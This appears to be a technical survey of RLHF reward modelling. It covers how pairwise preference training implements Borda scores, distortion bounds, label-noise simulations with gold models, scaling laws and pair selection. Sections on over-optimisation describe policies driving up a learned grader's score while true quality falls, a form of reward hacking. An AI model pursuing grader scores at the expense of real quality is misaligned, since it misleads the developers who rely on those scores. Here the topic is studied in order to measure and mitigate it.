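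Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof of the Borda result. Fix a prompt, and draw both candidates in each comparison independently from the same pool $D$. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$. The loss and its slope with respect to one answer's score are

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\log\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big], \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = D(y)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z)) - P(y\succ z)\big]$$

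At the minimum, every slope is zero, so the best scores $r^*$ satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(r^*(y)-r^*(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big] = \text{Borda}(y)$$

The left side is $f(r^*(y))$, where $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r^*(z))]$ is the same increasing function for every answer. An answer with a higher Borda score therefore always has a higher grader score. If both draws produce the same answer, the comparison counts in the proof as a tie, worth half a win. The grader's prediction is then also $\sigma(0)=1/2$, so ties add equally to both sides.

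Zermelo had this equation before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, but all three assumed that the votes followed the model. Halpern and colleagues credit the general version to a 2009 paper on voting and tournaments. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied it to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat a rater's identity as one case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects the choice but is not an input to the grader.

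Labelling instructions can be hidden context too. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained graders on a dataset in which some labels rewarded helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, a grader trained only on harmlessness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one 4% of the time, compared with 25% for a grader trained on both kinds. To get this effect, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data with the opposite instruction, because in the original data the grader could tell from the prompt which standard applied and learned to switch between them.

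### How a majority favourite can lose

Suppose 55% of raters rank three answers A over B over C, and 45% rank them B over C over A. A beats B with 55% of the votes and beats C with 55%, while B beats C unanimously. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the three answers' shares of the sampled candidates. Counting self-comparisons as ties,

$$\text{Borda}(A) = 0.5a + 0.55b + 0.55c, \qquad \text{Borda}(B) = 0.45a + 0.5b + c$$

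Subtracting, and using $a+b=1-c$,

$$\text{Borda}(B)-\text{Borda}(A) = -0.05(a+b) + 0.45c = 0.5c - 0.05$$

The grader therefore ranks B first once C makes up more than 10% of the candidates. C always ranks last, but its share determines whether A or B ranks first. In the table, A and B each make up half of the remaining candidates.

| C's share of candidates | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Borda score of C | Grader's first choice |
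|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.526 | 0.501 | 0.239 | A |
| 10% | 0.528 | 0.528 | 0.253 | Tie |
| 33% | 0.533 | 0.650 | 0.317 | B |

With equal shares, the fitted scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The grader then predicts that 63% of raters prefer B to A, when only 45% do. It also predicts that 73% prefer A to C, when 55% do, and that 82% prefer B to C, when all of them do. Each prediction is off by 18 points, and the two errors involving each answer cancel. On a test set with equal numbers of each pair, this grader matches 67% of choices, while one that put A first would match 70%.

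More labels don't help, because the calculation already assumes unlimited data. If A wins a share $p$ of the votes against each of B and C, and B always beats C, the threshold is A's margin of victory, $2p-1$, so narrow majorities are the easiest to overturn.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others was enough. The respondents had picked options instead of comparing pairs, so these figures depend on a model of how people choose.

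### Reducing votes to majority labels

Developers often collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority label. If they do this for every pair in the example, A always beats B and C in the data, and B always beats C. A then has the highest score no matter how often C appears. Halpern and colleagues equate this procedure with Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. Here A wins two, B wins one and C wins none. Because these labels are separable, the gaps between scores also tend to grow during training.

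An answer that wins a majority vote against every other answer is called a Condorcet winner. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that ordinary reward-based training doesn't always select this answer, although it does if the raters' choices follow a single Bradley–Terry model. Training on the true majority label for each pair guarantees that the Condorcet winner ranks first, but it treats a 51% win the same as a 99% win.

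That guarantee requires more votes than developers usually collect. The majority of three random raters favours A over B only 57% of the time, which raises the threshold for C from 10% to just 15%. If all three answers appear equally often, it takes about 19 votes per pair for A to rank first.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) also cites a result that RLHF respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison. This is compatible with the previous result, because "majority" here means the majority of votes collected on a pair, and a single vote is always that majority. It can still differ from the population's majority. In the example, the single vote favours B over A 45% of the time. A grader trained on many similar pairs with one vote each also learns from roughly the population's vote shares, so it again produces the Borda ranking.

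### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often produce the same answer in several wordings, and each wording counts as a separate candidate. Suppose the pool holds ten wordings of A, nine of B and one of C, and raters don't care about wording. C makes up 5% of the pool, so A ranks first. Adding two more wordings of C raises its share to 14% and puts B first, even though no rater's preferences have changed.

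Developers can merge exact copies before training, but *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) points out that this doesn't work for answers that differ by a synonym or a small change in grammar. The paper instead weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers is closer to it than to any other candidate. Answers in a crowded region share that region's weight, so adding another paraphrase hardly changes the scores. The proof requires raters' choice probabilities to change smoothly between similar answers. It also requires a measure of similarity, which now determines whether C counts for more or less than 10%. The weighting makes the result stable, but it doesn't show that the result is right.

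### Broad acceptability and blandness

B is a reasonable winner in the example, because 45% of raters rank it first and the rest rank it second, whereas 45% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability, which tends to select compromises and push divisive answers down. Developers may want this for a model that has to give everyone the same answer.

The compromise can override a clear majority. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three of five people rank blue first, red second and green third, while the other two rank red first, green second and blue third. Borda gives red 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins even though a majority ranks blue first. By the formula above, red wins only if green makes up more than 20% of the candidates.

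Shirali and colleagues illustrate blandness with three equally common types of rater. The first type values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second values the short summary at 4, the medium one at 1 and the long one at 0. The third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary has the lowest average value but the highest Borda score, though it wins only 50.3% of the votes against either alternative. Best-of-n selection would still choose it every time, whereas reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for drifting would barely favour it. Whether this is a failure also depends on how much weight to give averages, because the medium summary is the only one that nobody values at 0.

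Borda scores also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, A would come first however the pairs were sampled. A hired rater who sees a few random pairs can hardly do this alone, but an organised group of users could.

**Graders with limited flexibility.** The Borda result assumes that each answer's score can move freely, in which case an answer that every rater prefers to another also scores higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that this can fail if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, because weights that fit many contested pairs can put a unanimous pair in the wrong order. Training on majority labels doesn't prevent this. The paper proposes a different rule that orders unanimous pairs correctly and follows the majority on every pair whenever some setting of the weights can.

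### What anonymous votes cannot reveal

Whether A or B is better on average depends on how strongly raters feel, which rankings don't record. Suppose 55% of raters like A best, the other 45% like B best and A least, and everyone values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. A then averages 0.55. If A's supporters value B at 0.9, B averages 0.945 and is much better. If they value B at 0.1, with the same rankings, B averages 0.505 and A is better.

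Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always rank answers correctly by their average value to raters if it is given only anonymous pairwise votes. Their proof compares two answers. Every rater values the first at 0. In one population, half the raters value the second at 3 and half at −1, for an average of 1. In another, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. Each rater votes for the answer they value more, so both populations split 50–50. The method must therefore return the same ranking for both populations, which is wrong for one of them.

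That proof assumes that raters choose without error. Noisy raters reveal something about how strong their preferences are, because they choose more consistently when the gap between two answers is wide. Shirali and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds if the probability of choosing an answer varies continuously with the gap, as in the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose about a fifth of raters value the second answer 4 units above the first, while the others value it 0.5 below. Under Bradley–Terry, the votes split evenly, although the second answer is 0.4 units better on average. If every preference is reversed, the votes still split evenly, but the first answer is 0.4 units better on average.

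This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the gap grows. A rater with a gap of 4 chooses the preferred answer 98% of the time, so a stronger preference would barely change their choices. For scores that are weighted sums of features, *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that the standard loss weights raters in proportion to the curve's average slope at their gaps, so raters with strong preferences count less. The slope is 0.25 at a gap of zero and 0.018 at a gap of 4.

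Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, even when raters disagree, the Borda order matches the order by average value if raters' deviations from the average are independent between answers and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. A divisive answer breaks this condition because opinions of it vary more. Matching the average also isn't clearly desirable, since a few people with extreme preferences can dominate the average.

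### How much value can be lost

Even if nobody can identify the best answer, a method might reliably find a fairly good one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the shortfall with a ratio called distortion: the highest average value any policy could achieve, divided by the average value the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that a method can lose up to half the achievable value. Their main results assume the following:

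- There is one prompt with a fixed set of possible answers, and each rater values every answer between 0 and 1.
- Raters are independent draws from the population, and each follows a Bradley–Terry model based on their own values. The same number $\beta$ multiplies everyone's gaps.
- Both answers in a comparison are independent draws from one pool in which every answer can appear.
- The number of comparisons grows without limit.

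If each rater contributes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

Suppose a rater facing the widest possible gap in value picks the worse answer 1% of the time. Then $\beta$ is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. A loss this large can arise when 19% of raters value one answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while 81% value that answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The votes on every pair then split almost evenly, and slightly adjusting the shares of raters makes the split exact. The votes then don't distinguish the first answer from the rest, although its average value is 2.3 times that of any other.

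Borda's worst case is higher than this bound and at most its square, which is 5.5 for the same $\beta$. For large $\beta$, Borda's worst case is at least about twice the best possible. These figures apply if developers take the top-scored answer.

They can be far worse if the trained model must stay close to its starting point. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The grader fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare direct comparisons between the two answers the model does give, so it ranks those two wrongly. This resembles C deciding between A and B. The distortion grows exponentially with $\beta$, and it has no limit if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. The construction depends on a large mismatch between the compared answers and the model's own. It is not known whether the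 distortion can be as bad when raters compare the starting model's own outputs.

### Remedies and what they require

| Remedy | Aim | What it needs beyond anonymous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | Put a Condorcet winner first | Many votes per pair |
| Weighting by similarity | Ignore paraphrases | A distance between answers |
| Maximal lottery | Lowest possible distortion | No extra data, but a model that predicts every pair |
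| Proportional answers | Reflect the shares of raters | No extra data, but the shares are uncertain |
| Correction for disagreement | Get closer to average value | Labels known to come from the same rater |
| Learning from unanimous pairs | Recover average value | A label from every type of rater |
| Response times | Recover average value | The time each choice took |
| Separate answers for groups | Limit distortion in each group | Group membership, in training and in use |

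Instead of picking a single best answer, a maximal lottery assigns probabilities to answers so that no other mixture beats it on average in head-to-head votes. *Jackpot!* recommends it, and Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards it. Gölz and colleagues prove that this achieves the lowest possible distortion, even when the model must stay near its starting point. In the example, the lottery always picks A, however often C appears, because A is a Condorcet winner. It spreads over several answers only if majorities form a cycle.

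The 45% who rank A last may object. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that each answer appear at least roughly in proportion to the raters who rank it first. Pairwise vote shares limit what those proportions can be. At most 55% of raters can rank A first, at most 45% can rank B first, and none can rank C first, since B always beats it. These limits add up to 100%, so they give the exact proportions here, but vote shares usually don't. If half of raters rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank A over B over C and half rank C over B over A, but then half of raters rank A first, whereas none do in the first case.

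Linked labels make it possible to correct for disagreement. If $\Delta$ is a rater's own gap between two answers and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap, the share of votes is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

Ordinary training keeps only the first term. Shirali and colleagues estimate the variance from pairs of labels by the same rater, because these pairs show how strongly one of a rater's choices predicts another. They prove that standard estimation methods can't obtain the variance from anonymous labels.

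If every type of rater labels each pair, developers can recover the average preference exactly by training only on pairs where all types agree. For independent Bradley–Terry raters, the odds that all choose one answer rather than all choosing the other are $e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$, where $\Delta_u$ is the gap between the two answers' scores for type $u$, so the log-odds equal the average gap times the number of types. Shirali and colleagues tested this with three simulated types who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A grader trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average preference 93.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for ordinary training on anonymous labels. The gain required redrawing the choices for each pair until all three types agreed.

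Other methods collect a little more data from each rater. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater, or a choice of the best of three answers, can be enough to identify the mix of raters under further assumptions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time a rater takes to choose as a sign of how strongly the rater feels. It assumes everyone needs the same amount of evidence before deciding, so a cautious rater could look indifferent.

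If the developer knows which groups a user belongs to, the model can give different groups different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the optimal distortion bound to every group at once, even when groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees and one simulated comparison per person, its method had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-off group, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Both figures are modest, so the losses in a real population may be well below the theoretical worst case.

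Numerical ratings would show how strongly raters prefer one response to another, which pairwise comparisons don't record. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a grader trained by regression on raters' true values converges to the average value, whatever the mix of raters. Real ratings give this result only if a 7 means the same thing to every rater.

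## Simulated raters: label errors and the number of comparisons

Testing these theories requires answers with known true scores, which human raters can't supply. Researchers therefore replace the raters with a large existing grader, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller grader learns from the labels, and the gold model then scores the answers that the smaller grader selects. Labels cost almost nothing in this design, so researchers can choose how many to use and how many to make wrong.

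Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the design at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used the 6-billion-parameter grader from InstructGPT as the gold model and trained graders with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, a tenth of which they set aside for testing. Each label favoured the answer with the higher gold-model score, so the labels had no errors.

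### Selecting too hard

In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the grader picks the one it scores highest. A larger $n$ means harder selection. Researchers measure its strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities of answers after selection, $\pi$, and before it, $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

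The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing, and it grows as selection favours answers that the model rarely writes. An answer that outscores a share $u$ of the model's answers is $nu^{n-1}$ times as likely after selection as before. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

Picking the best of 16 answers gives a divergence of 1.8, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.0.

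Mild selection improves the answers by the gold model's standard too. Past some point the gold score levels off or falls, while the smaller grader's own score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation. If $d$ is the square root of the divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score from best-of-n selection follows

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)$$

where $a$ sets the early gain and $b$ sets how quickly it erodes. The gain peaks at $d=a/2b$. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger graders had a smaller $b$. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, but with a different formula and much larger divergences.

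Random mistakes in the grader's scores can't fully explain the fall. Suppose each score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Then, on average, the gold score rises half as much as the grader's score and never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the grader may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is the coverage problem from the theory of a single standard, and it arose here even though every label was correct.

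### Random errors in the labels

Suppose a fraction $e$ of labels is flipped at random. An answer that used to win a share $p$ of its comparisons now wins

$$p' = e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With 25% of labels flipped, a 90% win rate becomes 70% and a 60% win rate becomes 55%. Borda scores shrink towards one half by the same formula, so with unlimited data the grader would still rank answers in the same order. The fitted gaps shrink from 2.20 to 0.85 for the first pair and from 0.41 to 0.20 for the second. Errors also make each label less informative. For a pair that divides raters evenly, a label with error rate $e$ carries $(1-2e)^2$ as much information about the gap as an error-free label, so at 25% errors, four labels are as informative as one error-free label.

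Wu (2026) measured the effect in *Aligning to Illusions*, using 160,800 human comparisons released by the AI company Anthropic. He randomly swapped up to half of the labels before training, and used a grader trained on the original labels as the gold model. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average score gap on test pairs for a grader with 86 million parameters, while a grader with 2 billion parameters reached that point at 33%.

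Pairwise accuracy was a poor indicator of how much label errors changed the grader. Swapping 10% of labels lowered the smaller grader's accuracy by only 0.9 points, but it ordered 11% of test pairs differently from the original grader. Two graders trained on clean labels with different random seeds would probably also differ on some pairs. With 30% of labels swapped, the correlation between the smaller grader's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 to 0.29. Random errors favour neither long nor short answers, so this rise suggests that the grader first lost its ability to detect subtler signs of quality.

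With half the labels swapped, the labels contain no information, and picking the answer the grader scored highest out of 64 was no better than picking one at random. The grader's score for the picked answer still rose steadily with $n$, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the answers were improving.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement, citing agreement rates of 60–75% between human raters. Two raters who each make independent errors on 25% of pairs agree 62.5% of the time, so the simulated raters were near the noisy end of the human range. Agreement of 75% would correspond to an error rate of only about 15% for each rater.

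Coste and colleagues ran the experiment mainly to test a practical substitute for the pessimistic allowance for uncertainty. They trained five graders on the same data with different random seeds, then used either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty that grew with the variance between them. Neither method over-optimised in best-of-n selection, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. With a 44-million-parameter grader, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single grader when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter were wrong. Averaging the five scores without a penalty still led to over-optimisation when labels were wrong, because one grader's inflated score can raise the average.

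The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model was less effective than using five graders. In reinforcement learning with the noisy labels, a single grader needed a penalty 20 times as strong as the five-grader methods did to prevent over-optimisation, and the final model was noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score reached at a given divergence.

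### Which loss copes better with errors

Sun and colleagues used a gold model to compare the pairwise loss with their classification loss, which labels each single answer as a winner or a loser. The answers came from the language models Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B, each with and without extra training on demonstrations. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. The graders were small three-layer networks that took a fixed embedding of the prompt and answer as input. The researchers also tried decision trees for the classification loss.

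In this experiment, the simulated rater made more errors on close pairs. If the gold scores of two answers differ by $\Delta$, the rater picks the better one with probability $\sigma(k\Delta)$, so a larger $k$ means a more accurate rater. At $k=1$, the rater is right 52% of the time for a gap of 0.1 and 95% of the time for a gap of 3. Each grader learned from 40,000 labels and then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt.

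| Rater's care, $k$ | Errors, harmlessness data | Errors, helpfulness data | Loss that generally did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37% | 38% | Classification |
| 0.7 | 33% | 34% | Classification |
| 1 | 28% | 30% | Classification |
| 3 | 14% | 14% | Pairwise, or level |
| 5 | 9% | 9% | Pairwise, or level |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | Pairwise, or level |

Sun and colleagues put the crossover at about 10% errors. No setting fell between 14% and 28%, so its position is uncertain.

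They also varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. The classification loss did better at every size and improved more steadily as labels were added. But in the main version of this test, the raters made errors on 28–30% of pairs, and the classification loss already had the advantage at that error rate. The result therefore doesn't show that the classification loss makes better use of a small dataset when labels are accurate.

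The advantage over the pairwise loss is surprising because the pairwise loss assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the simulated raters follow exactly, with $k$ times the gold score as the hidden score. The difference must therefore come from how models learn from limited data under the two losses.

One plausible reason follows from the formulas, though it is an inference that Sun and colleagues did not test. Frequent errors keep the fitted scores close to zero. If $\Delta$ is now the gap between the grader's two scores and $m$ is their mean, the losses for one pair are then approximately

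$$\text{pairwise: } \log 2-\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{\Delta^2}{8} \qquad\quad \text{classification: } 2\log 2-\frac{\Delta}{2}+\frac{\Delta^2}{16}+\frac{m^2}{4}$$

Both losses reward a wider gap between the two answers' scores and penalise an excessive one, but only the classification loss also penalises a mean score far from zero. A few wrong labels can lead the pairwise loss to put a large weight on a feature such as topic, which varies a lot between prompts but only slightly between two answers to the same prompt. The classification loss discourages such a weight because it would give both answers in many pairs very high or very low scores.

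With accurate labels this protection matters less, and ignoring the opponent does more harm. At $k=0.5$, an answer wins 50% of the time against an equal and 62% against an opponent one unit worse. At $k=10$ it beats the worse opponent almost 100% of the time, so a win means little without knowing the opponent. Adding a penalty on $m^2$ to the pairwise loss would test the explanation. If it is right, the penalty should remove most of the classification loss's advantage under noise.

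The crossover may also be specific to these small networks. Sun and colleagues used one default configuration for each type of grader and trained for up to 30 passes over the data, with early stopping. The usual single pass gives graders less opportunity to memorise wrong labels.

### How gains grow with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that graders of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, even though the labels had no errors. Above that number, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To test whether the small datasets had provided too few training steps, the researchers went through the same data four times. This didn't change the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. More data also reduced over-optimisation, though they found no simple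 formula for the effect.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a scaling law in which the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest divergence allowed.

Their theory treats the gold scores of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. The best of $N$ such draws is, on average, about $s\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and reveals nothing about the rest. If a share $p$ of all answers suits a given prompt, even perfect knowledge of the compared answers can't do better than the best of about $2pM$ draws. The divergence limit separately restricts selection to roughly the best of $e^K$ draws. Together these limits give

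$$\text{gain}\;\le\; s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The researchers prove that a suitable set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this bound, even when raters make Bradley–Terry errors. They take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, compare every pair once, and rank the answers by win rate. Errors average out because each answer appears in many comparisons, whereas most answers in ordinary training data appear in only one.

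A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled 300 pairs of answers to each of 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot arena. The researchers trained graders with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each grader then chose the best of $n$ answers to each of 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$. In a second version of the experiment, they drew the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of them differ from the error-free labels.

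The table gives the share of variation in best-of-n gains ($R^2$) that four possible curves explain. Each curve has a fitted intercept and slope.

| Grader | Labels | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Error-free | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | 33.6% flipped | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion | 33.6% flipped | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

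With error-free labels, the proposed curve explained 98.9% of the variation for the 1.7-billion-parameter grader and 97.2% for the largest. Results were similar when Aouad and colleagues replaced best-of-n selection with an idealised form of reinforcement learning. The evidence is strong for sharply diminishing returns but weaker for the square root, because $\log M$ fits almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest grader with noisy labels.

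If data are the limiting factor, the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the attainable gain by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 40%. Raising it by about another 40% would take a trillion comparisons.

That figure is only a rough guide, because it leaves out $p$ and the fitted intercept. If 1% of answers suit a given prompt, the bound rises by 80% over the same range instead of 40%. The intercept also changes the percentage, since it shifts the gain at the starting point. A million comparisons is beyond the range tested. The smallest dataset tested is also unusual, because training used batches of 600 comparisons and that dataset allowed only one update.

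The number of prompts also grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest, so the curve shows the combined benefit of more labels and more varied prompts. Spreading a thousand comparisons over a thousand prompts might give much better results at the low end of the curve.

Choosing among 8,192 answers gives a divergence of 8.0, which $\log M$ passes at about 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the short formula predicts that the gains stop there, but the measured gains followed a rising curve up to 300,000 comparisons. The full bound is consistent with this if $p$ is below about 0.5%, but the experiment did not measure $p$.

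The theory implies that developers should select more strongly as they collect more data. The bound suggests setting $K$ near $\log(pM)$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify choosing among about ten times as many answers. Finding the best $n$ exactly is harder, because the researchers located each peak with the gold model, which developers working with human raters don't have.

### Errors that a gold model doesn't make

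A gold model applies one standard to every pair, so the simulations can't reproduce the conflicts between raters that make a grader's ranking depend on which answers are compared. Gao and colleagues also warn that gold models and the graders trained on their labels may be correlated in ways that human raters and graders are not. Gold models and graders are both neural networks built from similar language models, so a gold model's preferences may be easier for a grader to learn than a person's.

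Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) compared simulated raters with human ones in *AlpacaFarm*. They trained models on 10,000 human comparisons and on two kinds of simulated labels. One came from a single GPT-4 prompt. The other came from a pool of 13 simulated raters, which used several language models and prompts, with 25% of the labels flipped. The single GPT-4 rater agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But it was far more consistent than people were. One of its labels differed from the majority of three others from the same source 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool.

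Over-optimisation appeared with the human labels and with the noisy pool, but not with the single GPT-4 rater. A developer relying on the GPT-4 rater would have wrongly concluded that they could select much harder without harm. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even with perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency can't be its only cause, but it probably makes the decline start sooner. Before reinforcement learning, human judges preferred the model to a reference model 44% of the time. After it, they did so 43% of the time with the noisy pool's labels, 50% with the GPT-4 labels and 55% with human labels. The pool was noisier than real people, so human inconsistency alone probably does less harm. Dubois and colleagues found that the noisy simulation ranked training methods much as human feedback did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

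Simulating rater error by flipping labels at random leaves out errors that raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a rater's condition while working can bias their choices in a consistent direction on some prompts, and that raters who work under similar conditions can share this bias. If two answers are equally good, random flips leave the vote at 50–50 and the score gap at zero. A shared bias that moves the vote to 53% gives the favoured answer a score advantage of 0.12. Best-of-n selection can then amplify the bias by picking answers with whatever quality the raters overvalued.

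Wu's experiment included a crude version of consistent error. Reversing every label on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps nearly destroyed the grader's signal and was far more harmful than reversing 30% of labels at random. A rater who finds close pairs difficult would still get about half of them right, so the test resembles a shared bias more than confusion. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the widest gaps was much less harmful, which is puzzling because the pairwise loss penalizes confident errors most heavily.

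In Wu's experiment, the test labels kept their original order, so accuracy could reflect some of the damage. With real raters, the same people usually label both the training data and the held-out comparisons. A grader that learns their shared bias then scores higher on pairwise accuracy than one that avoids it.

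## Experiments on which pairs to label

In most of the simulations above, researchers drew pairs at random. A developer with a fixed budget can instead choose which pairs raters see. In theory, pairs of similar quality allow the most precise measurement of score gaps, but raters also pick the worse answer most often in these pairs. Close pairs worked better in some experiments, while pairs with a clear winner worked better in others. Much of this difference comes from how many labels the researchers had and what they wanted the grader to do.

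### How much one comparison reveals

Suppose a grader's score is a weighted sum of features, as it is in the last layer of a neural grader. Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine the weights. For one comparison it is

$$I = p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top$$

where $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two answers' features and $p$ is the probability that a rater picks the first. Information adds up over independent comparisons, and the inverse of the total approximates the spread of errors in the estimated weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at a score gap of 0 and about 0.045 at a gap of 3. For the same difference in features, one comparison between equals is therefore worth 5.5 comparisons at a gap of 3. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare an easy pair to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about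 either player.

The answers in a pair must also differ in their features. If the score depends on a single feature with a true weight of 1, a label's information about that weight is $\Delta^2p(1-p)$, where $\Delta$ is the score gap and $p$ is the probability that the better answer wins. This is zero at a gap of 0, 0.20 at 1, peaks at 0.44 at a gap of 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at 5, so the most informative pair is one where the better answer wins 92% of the time. With many features, two answers can differ a lot and still have the same score. If one is much more accurate and the other much clearer, the rater's choice helps show how raters trade accuracy against clarity. It doesn't show how much they would value an improvement in both, so a good set of pairs also needs variety.

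The factor $p(1-p)$ already accounts for the errors that a Bradley–Terry rater makes on close pairs. Careless clicks add more errors, but they aren't a reason to label easy pairs instead. If raters press the wrong button on 10% of all pairs, and the model allows for this, a tied pair loses 36% of its information and a pair with a gap of 3 loses 76%. The easy pair loses more because a surprising choice on it is now more likely to be a slip.

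### Selecting pairs by Fisher information

Shen and colleagues turned the formula into a selection rule called D-optimality. The goal is to find the batch of pairs whose combined information matrix has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. The features come from the grader's last hidden layer, and the probabilities from its current predictions.

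Trying every possible batch would take too long, so the researchers rate each pair by how strongly the determinant responds to it. Up to a constant, that rating is

$$\hat p(1-\hat p)\,d^\top M^{-1}d$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability, $d$ is the pair's feature difference and $M$ is the information matrix of all the candidate pairs. A pair rates highly if its result is uncertain and its feature difference is unusual among the candidates.

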